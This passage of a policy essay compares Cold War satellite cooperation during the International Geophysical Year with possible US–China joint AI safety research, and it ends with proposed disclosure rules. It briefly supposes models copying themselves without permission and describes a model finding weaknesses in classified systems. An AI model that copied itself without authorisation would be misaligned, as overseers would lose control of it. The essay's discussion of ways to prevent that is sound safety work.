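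Even within one country, such cooperation depends on politics. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Energy Department, which oversees the NNSA, then began reviewing its contracts with the company. Yet by June intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test its Mythos model on classified government systems.

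### Where the comparison with satellites fails

The parts of a satellite flight have rough equivalents in AI. Each comparison suggests something worth sharing, but each also fails somewhere.

| In the IGY | In AI | What carries over | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public satellite, secret launch vehicle | Public test results, secret model weights | A developer can describe what a model does without handing it over | Rivals can train their own models on its answers |
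| Tracking data | Verification data, such as the computing used in training | Partners can check a claim for themselves | Outsiders usually need the owner's permission to measure |
| Telemetry keys | Details of how testers ran an evaluation | Results mean little without them | The details may help someone build a more dangerous model |
| Argus | Undisclosed military use of shared work | Scientists may contribute without knowing the purpose | The use may leave nothing for outsiders to detect |

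A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Like the governments that showed their satellites and hid their rockets, a developer can publish test results and keep the weights secret. But while no one could learn to build an R-7 from Sputnik's radio signal, another developer can use a model's answers to train a model of its own. In this technique, called distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to produce similar answers, without needing the first model's weights.

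Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival can use it too. A joint program that released large numbers of a model's answers could therefore give away some of the model's ability, even if it kept the weights secret. The two governments would be sensitive to that loss. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they were exploring their incident channel in September 2026 amid accusations of AI theft.

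Tracking data are also a poor guide to verification. Moscow and Washington agreed to share orbits partly because neither could stop the other from measuring them. A company trains a model inside a building, and a satellite photograph may show the building and its power supply but not what the computers are doing. To prove what it has done, the company must let in an inspector or a measuring device. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to a closer precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site to try out methods for checking compliance with a treaty. Both governments were open about the military subject and did not need a scientific purpose as cover.

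The comparison between telemetry keys and evaluation details works better. If a laboratory announces that a model solved 60 percent of a set of problems, another laboratory cannot interpret that figure without knowing how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and how the testers worded the questions. Similarly, the Australians could not read their recordings of Sputnik 2's signals because Moscow refused to share the key. But if a laboratory publishes every test question, later models may be trained on the questions and score well without having improved.

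Argus is the most worrying comparison. Foreign stations could at least have recorded its auroras and trapped electrons if they had known when to look. If an army took a jointly developed method for making models follow instructions and used it to control weapons, the scientists who devised it might never find out. The agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement has a similar weakness, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

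The two periods also differ in who holds the knowledge. The Glenn L. Martin Company built Vanguard's rocket, but the government owned it and decided what to disclose. Today private companies own the most advanced American models. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes an executive order under which the government could examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if their developers volunteered. The same month, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Under such a directive, a foreign scientist in a joint program could not use the models that most needed study. A treaty between two governments would accomplish little unless it also specified what companies must provide and may refuse.

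### The case for a joint program and the case against

The best argument for a joint program is that secrecy can make a race faster and more dangerous. Korolev twice hurried Sputnik because he misread American plans, though the haste did little harm. An AI company that wrongly believed a rival was about to release a better model might cut short its safety tests, and a government might encourage it. Verified facts about each side's progress would make such mistakes less likely.

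Cooperation also doesn't require friendship. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American officials thought their country would be safer if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A country that learned to stop models from copying themselves without permission might share the method for the same reason.

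One argument against joint research is that many safety methods also make models more useful, so the country that is ahead has more to lose by sharing them. For example, developers commonly train models with human feedback, rewarding the answers that people prefer. This can make a model less harmful, but it also makes the model better at doing what its users ask. Quarles made a similar argument in 1957 against putting American instruments on a Sputnik. Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which opened in 1998, is a more recent example. Its work advanced AI everywhere, and American ventures of this kind also gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost.

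Joint tests of the most dangerous abilities would be especially hard to justify. According to Finley's official, Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure American government systems within hours, though it could not necessarily exploit them that fast. Members of a joint team measuring such skills would learn how to find the same kinds of weaknesses in each other's computers.

A government could also use a joint AI project as cover for obtaining foreign data or gaining access to foreign laboratories, as the Air Force used the IGY as cover for its spy balloons. Former officials cited by Chow defend talks with Beijing partly because they give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

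The objections are strongest against shared computing centers and joint work on cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. They are weaker against joint work on incident reports and methods of verification, which is also the work most likely to prevent a mistaken race. A program limited to these two subjects would resemble COSPAR, whose charter left out rockets and guidance. COSPAR lasted, but it never persuaded the Soviet Union to share what American scientists most wanted to know. A narrow AI program could also last for decades without making either side much safer, so its members would need to ask for particular facts from the start.

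### Rules for disclosure

The following rules are inferred from the IGY's successes and failures and have not been tested in AI research. They assume that rival governments, their scientists and the companies involved all sign the same agreement.

1. Before the work begins, the partners list what each will publish, what it will share only with the others and what it will withhold. The list names specific things, such as weights, training data, test questions and scores. The IGY's satellite agreements were too general for this.
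2. Anyone who reports a test result also reports the model's version, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the scoring method. Testers may withhold dangerous questions and answers, but they must say that they have done so.
3. When each side holds half of what both need, they give the halves to a neutral body, which releases them at the same moment. Moscow and the Australians might have accepted such an exchange for the key and the recordings from Sputnik 2.
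4. Before sharing a safety method, its developers compare a model with and without it on unrelated tasks, such as programming. If the method improves the scores by more than an agreed amount, they share their findings about safety and keep the method itself until all the partners agree to release it.
5. Partners declare who is paying for their work and any military use they already plan. They may refuse to answer a question, but they may not give a false answer, as NASA did about the U-2.
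6. The program publishes a list of its projects, and nobody may use its name for anything else. Such a list would have let foreign scientists see that the spy balloons were not part of the IGY.
7. A partner warns the others before any experiment that could affect their systems or spoil their measurements. If it believes that a warning would endanger its security, it discloses the experiment within thirty days. The United States took more than six months to disclose Argus.

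The fourth rule would be difficult to apply because a method that does little for one model may greatly improve another, so the partners would have to repeat the comparison as models changed. The fifth would be the hardest to enforce. A government can truthfully say that it plans no military use and change its mind a year later, so the partners would have to renew their declarations regularly. Even then, they would depend on insiders to reveal a lie. The seventh rule lets each government judge its own security, which it could abuse. But neither side would be likely to sign without that freedom, and a fixed deadline would still give scientists the dates they need to search their records.
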